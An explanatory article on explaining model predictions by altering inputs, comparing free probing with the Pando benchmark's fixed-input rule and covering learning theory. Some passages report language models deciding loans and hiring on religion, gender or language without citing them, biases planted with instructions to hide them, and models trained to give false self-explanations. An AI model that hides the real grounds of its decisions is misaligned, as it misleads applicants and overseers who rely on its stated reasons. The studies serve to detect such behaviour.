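# Altering a Model's Inputs to Explain Its Predictions, and the Rules That Forbid It

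## What it means to explain a prediction by changing its input

Counterfactual probing is a way to find out why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. An investigator changes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two answers. This requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. The method belongs to explainable AI, the study of how to make models' decisions understandable to people.

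*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods of explaining models. One of the small language models trained for it reads a description of a car and recommends for or against buying it. Each description has ten named fields, such as brand, price and fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). The model recommends buying one car in the data, a new white 2006 Toyota with 412 horsepower, front-wheel drive, seven seats, a cloth interior, a price of $62,395 and a fuel economy of 29 mpg. If we change 29 to 59 and leave the other nine fields alone, the answer should become no, because the model was trained to follow a randomly drawn rule that recommends cars with low mpg, rejects those with high mpg and ignores every other field. An exception for this car is possible but unlikely, because *Pando* kept only models that matched their rule on more than 95% of validation cases.

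The model receives the ten values as ordinary prose. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which reuses these car models, gives a sample that begins "A 2020 black BMW with 300 horsepower, AWD drivetrain, 30 MPG" and continues to the price. In this literature, a "model organism" is a model that researchers have given a known trait in order to study it.

Asking the model for its reasons would be quicker, but the reply may be wrong. Zhong and colleagues began a reply about a rejected car with "no, because", and another of their car models completed it with "it is not a 2015 black". That model's rule combines colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but not year. Someone who changed the year and got the same answer would have reason to doubt the model's explanation.

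Here x is the original input and f(x) is the model's answer to it. The model's answer when field j takes the value v and every other field keeps its value in x is written f(x with field j set to v). For the Toyota, f(x) is yes and, by the rule, f(x with mpg set to 59) is no. The choice of v matters as much as the choice of field. Setting mpg to 30 would leave the answer at yes, and an investigator who tried only that value might conclude that the model ignores fuel economy. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that we can meaningfully ask how far a field is responsible for an answer only after specifying what the field should have been instead.

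### Three things called a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Writers on explanation use the word for a probe, a kind of explanation, and a claim about cause and effect in the world, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

A probe changes a field of the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. A changed answer proves that the field can make a difference to this model on this input, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores the field. Under a rule that combines colour, horsepower and drivetrain, for example, changing the colour may have no effect for one car, because its horsepower and drivetrain already determine the answer, yet flip the answer for another.

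A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have offered it had the income been £45,000 and everything else the same. If the model's cut-off is 32 miles per gallon, the counterfactual explanation for the Toyota is "33", the nearest whole number that changes the answer. The probe at 59 shows that fuel economy matters, and the counterfactual explanation also shows how small a change would have been enough.

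Finding it is an optimisation problem. In the version that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) set out in *Algorithmic Recourse*, one searches among all inputs x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x) and takes the one with the smallest distance d(x, x′), optionally leaving out implausible candidates. For models that return a score rather than a yes or no, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

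λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score one would like to reach. The squared term penalises missing that score, the distance term penalises straying from the original, and the weight λ goes up step by step until the score comes close enough to y′.

Finding the smallest change requires choosing a distance d that puts unlike fields on one scale. Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. To reach an average prediction using squared distance in raw units, the search changed the grade-point average to 8.4, which is outside any sensible range, and the exam score to 20.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that is large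 for a grade-point average adds relatively little to this distance. When the researchers divided each change by the typical spread of its field, the search for the same student and model left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

A field's absence from such an explanation is also weak evidence that the field was irrelevant. In the same experiment, with the rescaled distance, the explanations for the two Black students included a change of race and those for the three white students did not mention it, though the network used race throughout. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on it, but that race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

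According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a counterfactual explanation is always true of the model because it uses the model's actual predictions. Some other methods fit a simpler approximation to the model and explain the approximation instead.

An explanation made by changing a model's input describes the model and need not be true of anything else. Changing income on a loan form shows how the model responds to the form, not what earning more would do for the borrower, which is a causal claim about the world. Karimi and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A lender's model approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000 and is refused. If only the salary field changes, it has to rise to $100,000. But suppose that people in this applicant's position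 save 30% of what they earn. A real raise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total is $85,000 plus five times $28,000, or $225,000. The applicant would get the loan after that raise, even though changing only the salary field to $85,000 still gives a refusal.

Advice taken directly from the altered input would have the borrower do more than necessary, and in other cases it might not help at all. Karimi and colleagues also describe a farming team whose model predicts a better rice yield at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy uphill lowers the temperature too, and with both changes the predicted yield may not improve.

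A probe is still a causal experiment, but a narrow one. Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true features and the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but an investigator who alters an input deliberately makes them differ. Changing the fuel economy entered for the Toyota doesn't change the 29 miles to the gallon that the car actually does. To interpret the result, the investigator needs to know only that the entered values cause the output, which a computer program guarantees. The investigator doesn't need to know how fuel economy relates to horsepower in real engines.

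Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. In their example, a woman might trust a man more because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would trust him less" would then be a correct statement about her, without implying that star signs make people honest. They also have a practical reason for leaving the causes out, which is that counterfactual explanations can help people find mistakes in their own records. If a clerk typed the wrong salary, correcting it changes only that field, so the salary-only answer is the right one. The objection from Karimi and colleagues applies to using the explanation as advice on how to act, but the explanation still holds as a description of the model.

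### Access, queries and fixed inputs

What an investigator can learn also depends on what the model's owner or a test's designer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as permission to design inputs for a system, run it on them and analyse the outputs. White-box access includes the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes an input) and its gradients (how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in some quantity). It also includes permission to train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between and might reveal, say, the probability the model assigns to each answer. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses the internals.

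*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination. Casper and colleagues stress the limits of such access. Evaluators can't try every possible input to a system, so they use rules of thumb to choose which to try, and those choices bias the findings. Even in the toy car world, the permitted values of the ten fields combine to give about 16 trillion different cars.

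A query runs the model on one input and returns the model's answer. A method's query budget is the number of queries it may make. The Toyota alone has 95,587 altered copies that differ from it in a single field, nearly all of them in price. No realistic budget covers them all, so a method has to choose well which ones to run.

Testing an explanation requires held-out inputs, whose answers the investigator has not seen. Zhong and colleagues sample 100 inputs for each model, reveal the answers to ten picked at random, and hold out the other 90. Held-out accuracy is the share of those 90 answers that an explanation predicts correctly. For the fuel-economy model, an automated investigator given the ten answers and some white-box readings proposed "yes if mpg is at most 32, otherwise no", which predicted 97% of the held-out answers.

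The ten answers could not fix that threshold exactly. The highest mpg to get a yes was 30 and the lowest to get a no was 35, so the cut-off could have been any whole number from 30 to 34. Four altered copies of the Toyota, at 31, 32, 33 and 34, would normally settle it, but the benchmark's fixed-input rule forbids them. Every method must work from the same given inputs, with "no new/modified inputs". This differs from a small query budget, because someone free to design ten queries could include those four copies, while the contents of ten given inputs are left to chance. In the terms of Casper and colleagues, a black-box method under a fixed-input rule can still use the outputs but cannot design the inputs.

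### Three positions on altered inputs

Researchers who favour free alteration think that anyone explaining a model should be able to use whatever inputs the question calls for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* supports this by pointing out that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly and that its outputs are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Others favour fixed inputs. Zhong and colleagues, for example, give every method in their benchmark the same evidence, so that a difference in score reflects what the method extracted from the model rather than which inputs it used. A line of work in statistics that includes *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) proposes measuring a field's importance from observed inputs only, because altered inputs can describe things that cannot exist. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the example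 of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic.

Some of these positions answer different questions. Fixing the inputs is a rule for comparing methods, so a person could defend it for a benchmark and still alter inputs freely in an audit. A fixed input also doesn't have to be an observed one. A computer program generated the benchmark's cars by picking each number at random from its range, independently of the other fields. Every method in the test is therefore given the same 2006 Toyota with 412 horsepower, even though such a car may never have existed.

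## The case for altering inputs

When an investigator alters part of an input and keeps everything else the same, any change in the answer must come from the alteration. An investigator who only uses inputs that happen to be available can't be sure what caused the answers, even when an explanation fits those inputs perfectly.

For example, at least two rules fit all ten answers that Zhong and colleagues revealed for the fuel-economy model. One is "recommend cars with at most 32 mpg". Another is "recommend front-wheel-drive cars from 2009 or earlier and all-wheel-drive cars from 2015 or later", which ignores fuel economy. Someone limited to these ten cars may prefer the fuel-economy rule because it is simpler, but can't show that the other rule is wrong. The model's answer for a single altered car can rule out one of them. The white 2006 Toyota has front-wheel drive and gets 29 mpg, so both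 rules recommend it. If its fuel economy is changed to 59 mpg, the drivetrain-and-year rule still recommends it, but the fuel-economy rule doesn't.

More random cars would eventually separate the two rules as well, because the benchmark's program picks each field independently. In real records, fields are often correlated. Suppose that in a dealer's files, every car with low mpg has a powerful engine and every car with high mpg has a weak one. A model that relies on mpg and a model that relies on horsepower could then give the same answer for every car on file, however many there are. Testing both models on a car with high mpg and a powerful engine would distinguish them, provided that neither reacts oddly to such an unusual car.

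The argument assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. The investigator then has to repeat the runs or compare many pairs of inputs.

### A worked search

Suppose the car model outputs yes for every car with at most 32 mpg and no for the rest, and the investigator doesn't know this. The search starts from two of the revealed cars. The yes-car is the 2006 Toyota at 29 mpg. The no-car is a used black 2024 BMW with 187 horsepower, front-wheel drive, 59 mpg, five seats, a leather interior and a price of $66,879. The two cars differ in nine of their ten fields, so comparing them doesn't reveal which field matters.

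The investigator puts the fields in a fixed order: brand, year, colour, horsepower, drivetrain, mpg, seats, interior, condition, price. Hybrid m is a made-up car that takes its first m fields from the no-car and the rest from the yes-car, so hybrid 0 is the yes-car and hybrid 10 is the no-car. The answer has to change from yes to no somewhere between them, and each step from one hybrid to the next changes at most one field. Repeatedly testing a hybrid near the middle of the remaining range quickly finds a step where the answer changes.

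| Query | Hybrid | mpg | Answer | Where the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | yes | between hybrids 5 and 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 59 | no | between hybrids 5 and 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 59 | no | between hybrids 5 and 6 |

Hybrids 5 and 6 differ only in fuel economy but get different answers, so the model's answer depends on fuel economy. Finding them took three queries, and ten fields never need more than four. The method works for any rule, however complicated, because if two inputs get different answers, the answer must change somewhere between them. The number of queries grows slowly with the number of fields, so 1,000 fields need at most 10 and a million need at most 20.

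The same halving finds the threshold, the highest value that still gets a yes. Hybrid 5 gets a yes at 29 mpg and a no at 59, so the threshold is one of the 30 whole numbers from 29 to 58. The investigator tries 44 (no), 36 (no), 32 (yes), 34 (no) and 33 (no), so the threshold is 32. Five queries are always enough for 30 candidates, so the whole search takes at most nine.

In this example, altering the inputs took eight runs of the model, or ten including the two starting cars. The ten random cars that Zhong and colleagues reveal do not determine the cut-off or exclude the rule about drivetrain and year. An investigator without a starting pair could find one in a few runs. Under the benchmark's rules, the answer is yes for between 40% and 60% of cars, so a second random car gets a different answer from the first about half the time.

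The main gain from the search is certainty about which field the model uses, though it doesn't prove that fuel economy is the only field that matters. Hybrid 5 is a BMW, and a model could have a different cut-off for Toyotas. The extra precision helps little in a test that scores predictions on random cars, since only about 2% of them fall at each whole number of mpg.

### Why rules over several fields cost more

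A three-field rule in the benchmark is a decision tree that tests the fields one at a time and sorts cars into eight branches, each with its own yes-or-no answer. Different branches may test the fields in a different order and use different thresholds, so what an investigator learns in one branch may not hold in another.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives an example with 1,000 on-off fields, of which only three matter. The answer is yes if field 1 is on and field 375 is off, or if field 1 is off and field 888 is on. Changing field 375 changes the answer only when field 1 is on, and changing field 888 does so only when field 1 is off, so an investigator has to test with field 1 on and with it off.

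A thorough plan for the car models would take one car from each of the eight branches and change each of its ten fields once, which comes to 80 queries. Finding a threshold on price can take 17 more, because there are about 95,000 possible prices.

Finding the relevant fields one at a time takes fewer queries. Once a hybrid search has found one, the investigator draws random cars with the same value in that field until two of them get different answers. Some other field must explain the difference, and another hybrid search finds it in at most four queries. The investigator repeats this for each combination of values of the fields found so far, until no more differing pairs turn up. However, the investigator still has to learn the answer for each combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every field that the rule uses.

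Each added field also doubles the number of branches that random inputs have to cover, and the investigator can't choose inputs to test the branches they miss. If all branches are equally likely, ten random cars miss an average of about two of the eight branches in a three-field rule, and more than half of the 16 in a four-field rule. For models trained without explanations, Zhong and colleagues' automated investigator, using only the ten revealed answers, correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out answers for one-field rules, but only 64.5% for three-field rules and 57.2% for four-field rules.

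Even with white-box readings, the investigator left horsepower out of its rule for the model that uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. It proposed "yes if the car is white and has front-wheel drive", which predicted 75% of the held-out answers. Trying a low and a high horsepower on one white front-wheel-drive car would have directly tested whether horsepower mattered. Zhong and colleagues describe letting the investigator choose its queries as a natural next step, especially for deeper trees, where random queries often miss informative branches.

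### What a probe can show, and two ways it can miss

When changing a numerical field changes the answer, it shows both that the model depends on that field and the direction of the effect. For example, raising the hybrid's fuel economy changed the answer from yes to no. A halving search then finds the threshold, as long as there is only one. If a model recommended cars between 20 and 32 mpg and again between 45 and 50, the search would find one boundary and miss the other three.

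Probes can also detect an interaction, which means that the effect of one field depends on the value of another. This takes four runs of the model. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the investigator calculates

f(x) − f(x with A changed) − f(x with B changed) + f(x with A and B changed)

If the effects of the two fields simply add up, the result is zero. Any other result shows an interaction.

Changing a field that matters can leave the answer the same, for example because the new value didn't cross the threshold. If the investigator replaces the Toyota's 29 mpg with another random value from the permitted range, 10 to 60, the answer stays at yes for 22 of the 50 possibilities, so a single random change has a 44% chance of missing the only field that matters. Trying both ends of the range catches every rule with a single threshold, but not one that singles out a band in the middle. A gradient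 estimates the effect of a tiny change, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a value, but it requires white-box access.

The other reason is that either of two fields may be enough on its own. Suppose that a model says yes if a car is new or has front-wheel drive. The 2006 Toyota is both. Changing it to used or to all-wheel drive leaves the answer at yes, because the other field is still enough, but changing both gives a no. Someone who changed one field at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they decide the answer. The formula above gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which shows the interaction.

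Testing every pair of fields would solve this problem. Ten fields have only 45 pairs, but 100 fields have 4,950, and a rule with three sufficient conditions would require testing triples. A hybrid search avoids the problem by accumulating changes. In a search between the Toyota and a used all-wheel-drive car, changing the drivetrain at hybrid 5 has no effect, but changing the condition at hybrid 9 flips the answer. The search requires a car with the opposite answer, and it finds one relevant field at a time, so the investigator has to search again to find drivetrain.

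Ordinary text often conveys the same information in several ways. A résumé may indicate a person's gender through a first name, pronouns and membership of a women's society. If an investigator changes only the pronouns and the model's answer stays the same, the model may still have used gender, because it could infer it from the name.

### Chosen queries against random examples

Computational learning theory studies how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn an unknown rule. Much of it builds on a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs with their answers and must produce a rule that is probably approximately correct, meaning with high probability it is wrong on only a small share of inputs. In an extended version, the learner may also choose an input and ask for its answer. Researchers call this a membership query, and counterfactual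 probing consists of such queries.

In 1988 Dana Angluin showed how much a learner can gain from altering inputs. According to Servedio, she adapted an algorithm of Valiant's into a simple, efficient one for learning rules that give a yes when any one of several sets of conditions is met, and in which no condition counts against a yes. For example, a lender might approve applicants who have either a good income and a clean record, or a guarantor. Suppose an approved applicant has all three and also owns a home. The learner removes these attributes one at a time, putting one back only if its removal changes the answer to no.

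The learner removes the home, then the guarantor, and the answer stays yes both times. Without the guarantor, removing the income changes the answer to no, so the learner puts the income back. The same happens with the record. After four queries, the learner has found that income and record are together enough for a yes. If the learner had restored each attribute before removing the next, all four answers would have been yes, and no attribute would have seemed to matter. This is the "either is enough" problem again, and Angluin's method avoids it by leaving off any attribute whose removal doesn't change the answer.

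To find the guarantor condition, the learner needs an approved applicant who lacks a good income, a clean record, or both. In Angluin's setting, the learner can get one through an equivalence query, in which it proposes a complete rule and either learns that the rule is right or receives an input on which it is wrong. Equivalence queries aren't available for real models, but Angluin also showed that testing the proposed rule on random inputs is a good substitute. If a rule is wrong on more than 5% of inputs, the chance that it passes 59 random tests is below 5%. Free alteration therefore works best together with random inputs, which can expose a mistake the investigator didn't think to look for.

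Without membership queries, rules of this kind are essentially as hard to learn as rules in which conditions may also count against a yes. The fastest known method for that wider class takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of fields. With queries, learning rules of the first kind takes time only polynomial in the number of fields and the number of sufficient sets.

A similar gap exists for rules that depend on only a few fields. Suppose there are n on-off fields and an unknown k of them determine the answer. Theorists call such a rule a k-junta. With random examples, the obvious method is to try every set of k fields, which takes time proportional to about nᵏ. *Learning functions of k relevant variables* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2004) gave the first substantial improvement, reducing the exponent from k to about 0.7k when every combination of field values is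 equally likely. Gregory Valiant later reduced it to about 0.6k, and *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) still describes finding a much faster algorithm as a major open problem.

Servedio calls the solution with membership queries straightforward. A binary search like the one with the hybrid cars finds the relevant fields, and the total time is polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. If ten of 1,000 fields matter, 2ᵏ is 1,024, while nᵏ is 10³⁰, which the improved exponents reduce to about 10²¹ and 10¹⁸. These figures leave out constant factors and, for queries, the polynomial in n, but the gap is too large for these to change the comparison. No one has yet found a fast general method that uses only random examples, though no one has proved that it's impossible.

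### How many examples, and how much computation

The difficulty with random examples isn't necessarily that the learner needs many of them. Servedio gives a standard bound for a learner that picks any rule consistent with the examples from a finite set H of possible rules. To be wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than

(1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

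random examples. With 1,000 on-off fields of which three matter, there are about 166 million ways to choose the three fields and 256 possible rules for each choice. For ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 550 examples. That is a small number for so many possible rules. The hard part is finding a rule that fits, and the number of candidates grows enormously as more fields matter.

A parity rule shows the difference most clearly. It outputs yes when an odd number of certain fields are on. If two or more fields count and each field is on or off at random, no single field correlates with the answer, so a search for the individual fields that best predict it would find nothing. Random examples are still enough to find the rule quickly because each one becomes a linear equation, as the blog post *the junta problem* (2009) explains.

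Suppose there are four fields, and let cᵢ be 1 if field i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Only whether a sum is odd or even matters, so 1 + 1 = 0. If an input has fields 1 and 2 on and the answer is yes, then c₁ + c₂ = 1. Suppose three more examples give c₂ + c₃ = 1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 and c₂ + c₄ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1. Then c₂ = 0, c₁ = 1 and c₄ = 0, so fields 1 and 3 count. A computer can solve such equations for thousands of fields.

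The method fails if some of the answers are wrong at random. A moderate number of examples would still be enough to identify the right rule if a computer could compare every possible parity, but there are 2ⁿ of them. According to Servedio, no efficient algorithm is known and most researchers believe that none exists. An investigator who can choose the queries needs few examples and little computation, because flipping a field changes the answer exactly when that field counts, so one flip per field is enough. If errors occur independently from run to run, the investigator can correct for them by repeating each query a few times and taking the majority answer.

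In other cases, choosing the inputs reduces the number of examples needed. Binary search finds a price cut-off among 95,000 values in 17 queries. With 100 randomly chosen cars instead, the closest observed prices on either side of the cut-off would still be about $1,900 apart on average.

On a small benchmark, queries lose most of their computational advantage. With ten fields there are only 120 ways to choose three, and a computer can quickly try them all. Chosen queries still tend to be more informative, but ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 rules, whoever chooses the inputs, so no method could reliably find an exact price cut-off in ten queries.

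Some rules are also easy to learn from random examples. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* (2005) names parity and monotone rules as two important classes with fast algorithms. In a monotone rule, turning a field on can never change the answer from yes to no, so each relevant field tends to push the answer in one direction and correlates with it in the data. The theoretical case for chosen queries is strongest for rules with many fields that interact in complicated ways.

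The investigator doesn't always have to choose the inputs. *MCMC Learning* (2013) considers examples that come from a random walk, in which each input is a random modification of the one before. A learner can then identify the relevant fields by tracking which changes altered the answer. Much of the benefit of altering inputs comes from having pairs that differ very little. A fixed set of inputs could in principle contain such pairs, but a set of ten independently drawn cars almost certainly won't.

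### A factor that models used and did not mention

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out factors that influence their decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) altered inputs to look for such factors. They tested seven models from 2025 on whether to interview a job candidate (1,336 inputs), approve a loan (2,500 inputs) or admit a student (1,500 inputs).

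The procedure is automatic and needs only black-box access. A language model reads 30 of the task's inputs, but none of the tested model's answers, and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's gender or writing style. For each factor, the system produces two versions of an application that should differ only in that factor, and the tested model decides on both. Another language model checks whether the tested model cited the factor as a reason. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating it from the application does not.

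The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If a factor had no influence, random variation would flip decisions in its favour about as often as against it. A clear imbalance therefore indicates a real effect, even when the model's answers vary from run to run. Because the researchers tested many factors, they required stronger evidence for each one to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. They classified a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses in the flipped pairs.

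Religion affected the loan decisions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. If religion had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a million tests. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion.

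In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one with the explanation that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a reader who saw only one of the applications would have no reason to doubt it.

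An effect of this size would also be difficult to find by comparing different applicants. Differences in income, debt and credit history affect the approval rate far more than religion does, and in real records they may vary along with religion. Comparing two versions of the same application removes those differences but requires many queries. Testing one factor on all 2,500 loan applications takes 5,000 runs of the model, compared with eight for the fuel-economy rule, where a single change always flips the answer.

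Some of the other results involved factors that the researchers hadn't specified in advance. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 percentage points, although the job description mentioned no language. Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4 points. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender as a reason.

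xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such factors much more often. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the loan task, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study's rules count that as a mention, so the procedure drops the factor even if it influenced the decision. The reported list of unmentioned factors is therefore probably incomplete.

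Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the procedure on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and to hide the bias from its reasoning in 40 cases and state it in another 40. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, with the right direction each time, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the checking model misclassified related financial terms as a mention of the factor.

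The main weakness is that changing only one thing in a text is harder than changing one field in a table. A rewritten application may differ in unintended ways, and a female name may suggest an occupation as well as a gender. The researchers used a language model to screen the rewrites, and it rejected 42% of the proposed factors. Its ratings came within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some flawed pairs probably remained. The researchers think such flaws are unlikely to explain all of their results, because the same patterns appeared across thousands of inputs and several companies' models. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect and leave others to decide whether a particular effect is unfair.

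*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a sentence stating a patient's race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the question alone, or 20.3%. But the added sentence also gave an age, which was 45 unless the question already began with one, so it could introduce a 45-year-old patient at the start of a case about a newborn. A changed answer might be a response to that contradiction and not to race or sex. The paper describes its test as a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention.

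Even a perfectly controlled alteration tests only the factor someone thought to alter. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't find an influence that the suggesting model never proposes, although people can add their own proposals. Hybrid inputs avoid this problem for the cars, where the list of fields is complete, but a loan application written in ordinary prose has no such list.

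## The case for fixing the inputs

Altering inputs freely suits an investigator who wants to understand one model, but it makes methods hard to compare. Suppose two investigators can run any inputs they like on the same model, and only one can also read its gradients. If the one with gradients predicts the model's answers better, the gradients may have helped, or that investigator may have chosen more revealing inputs. Requiring both to use the same inputs rules out the second explanation.

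Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to test whether white-box methods help predict a model's behaviour beyond what can be learned from its inputs and outputs alone.

### How *Pando* works

The benchmark consists of 720 models, each a separately trained copy of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open language model from Google. A third decide whether to buy a car, a third whether to watch a film, and a third whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. For each model, a program generates a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields, and the researchers train the model to follow it.

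Each model trains on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different phrasings, so that it can't rely on the wording. The test uses a phrasing that never occurred in training. Roughly one model in ten scores below 95% accuracy on this test, and the researchers discard it and train a replacement.

The models also differ in how they were trained to explain their answers. Zhong and colleagues trained 240 models on bare yes-or-no answers, 240 on answers followed by the true reason, and 240 on answers followed by a false reason, taken from another random tree that shares no field with the real one. In the policy scenario, for example, the real rule might flag a request because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model trained on false explanations would flag the same request, but its stated reason might be that the user is unauthorised, the request's complexity is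 above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50. An investigator who believed this would look at three fields that have no effect.

For a given model, all methods receive the same ten labelled inputs and use the same two helper models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reads the ten inputs, their answers and the output of at most one tool, then writes a rule in plain language. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to the 90 held-out inputs. The instructions to both helpers stay the same, so the methods differ only in what the tool adds.

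### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool may appear to uncover a hidden rule that prompting the model would also have revealed. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting information out of a model by prompting it. Anyone who never tried prompting would credit the tool with a discovery that needed no access to the model's internals. The three kinds of training let the researchers control how much prompting can reveal.

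They also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D stand for the ten inputs and their answers, V for the model's self-explanation and W for the tool's output. X is a new input and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc\*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y from X, D and V, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the accuracy of the best one that also has W. Their Proposition 2.1 is

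0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured here in nats. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, or about 0.693 nats.

If the tool adds 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1, so accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. A tool can get very close to this limit. Suppose the ten answers leave even odds for a new car, and the tool's output points to the right answer 60% of the time. That output contains 0.0201 nats and raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 60%.

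Information can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the answer is yes with 90% probability, and the tool changes this to 80% or 100%, equally often. The tool adds about 0.075 nats of information, for which the formula would allow a gain of up to 19 points. But the best guess is yes in either case, so the gain is zero.

The proof starts with someone who thinks the answer is yes with probability p. They should guess the likelier answer, and will be right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool's output changes p to q, their probability of being right can rise by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality bounds |q − p| by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over all cases, this divergence equals the mutual information. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average,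 which gives the formula.

D appears in both terms of the difference in accuracy. If an investigator with a tool could also choose new inputs, D would change along with W. The limit would then no longer apply, because the new inputs alone might produce a large gain. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep D the same for every method.

In their main experiments, however, each method adds either a self-explanation or a tool's output to the ten answers, but not both. The scores therefore show which of the two helps more, but not how much a tool would add for someone who already has the self-explanation, which is the difference in the proposition.

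### Results with ten shared inputs

Two of the white-box methods use gradients. Ordinary gradient attribution scores each field by how much a tiny change in its internal representation shifts the model's preference for yes over no. RelP (relevance patching) computes similar scores but modifies the rules for passing the signal back through the network.

The other tools describe the model's activations. The logit lens translates activations at intermediate layers into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. A related method finds the words whose internal representations most resemble the activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that come with short descriptions, such as "car brand and model information". Circuit tracing produces a graph of how features like these influence each other and the answer.

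Two baselines use no language model to find the rule. A tree vote generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and lets them vote on each new input. A nearest-neighbour method copies the answer of the most similar labelled input.

The table gives Zhong and colleagues' results, averaged over the three scenarios and over rules with one to four fields. Field F1 combines precision (the share of named fields that are correct) with recall (the share of correct fields that are named). For the model that uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain, an explanation that names only colour and drivetrain has 100% precision and 67% recall, so its F1 is 80%.

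| Added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | F1, no explanations | F1, true explanations | F1, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Self-explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
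| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Similar words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Tree vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
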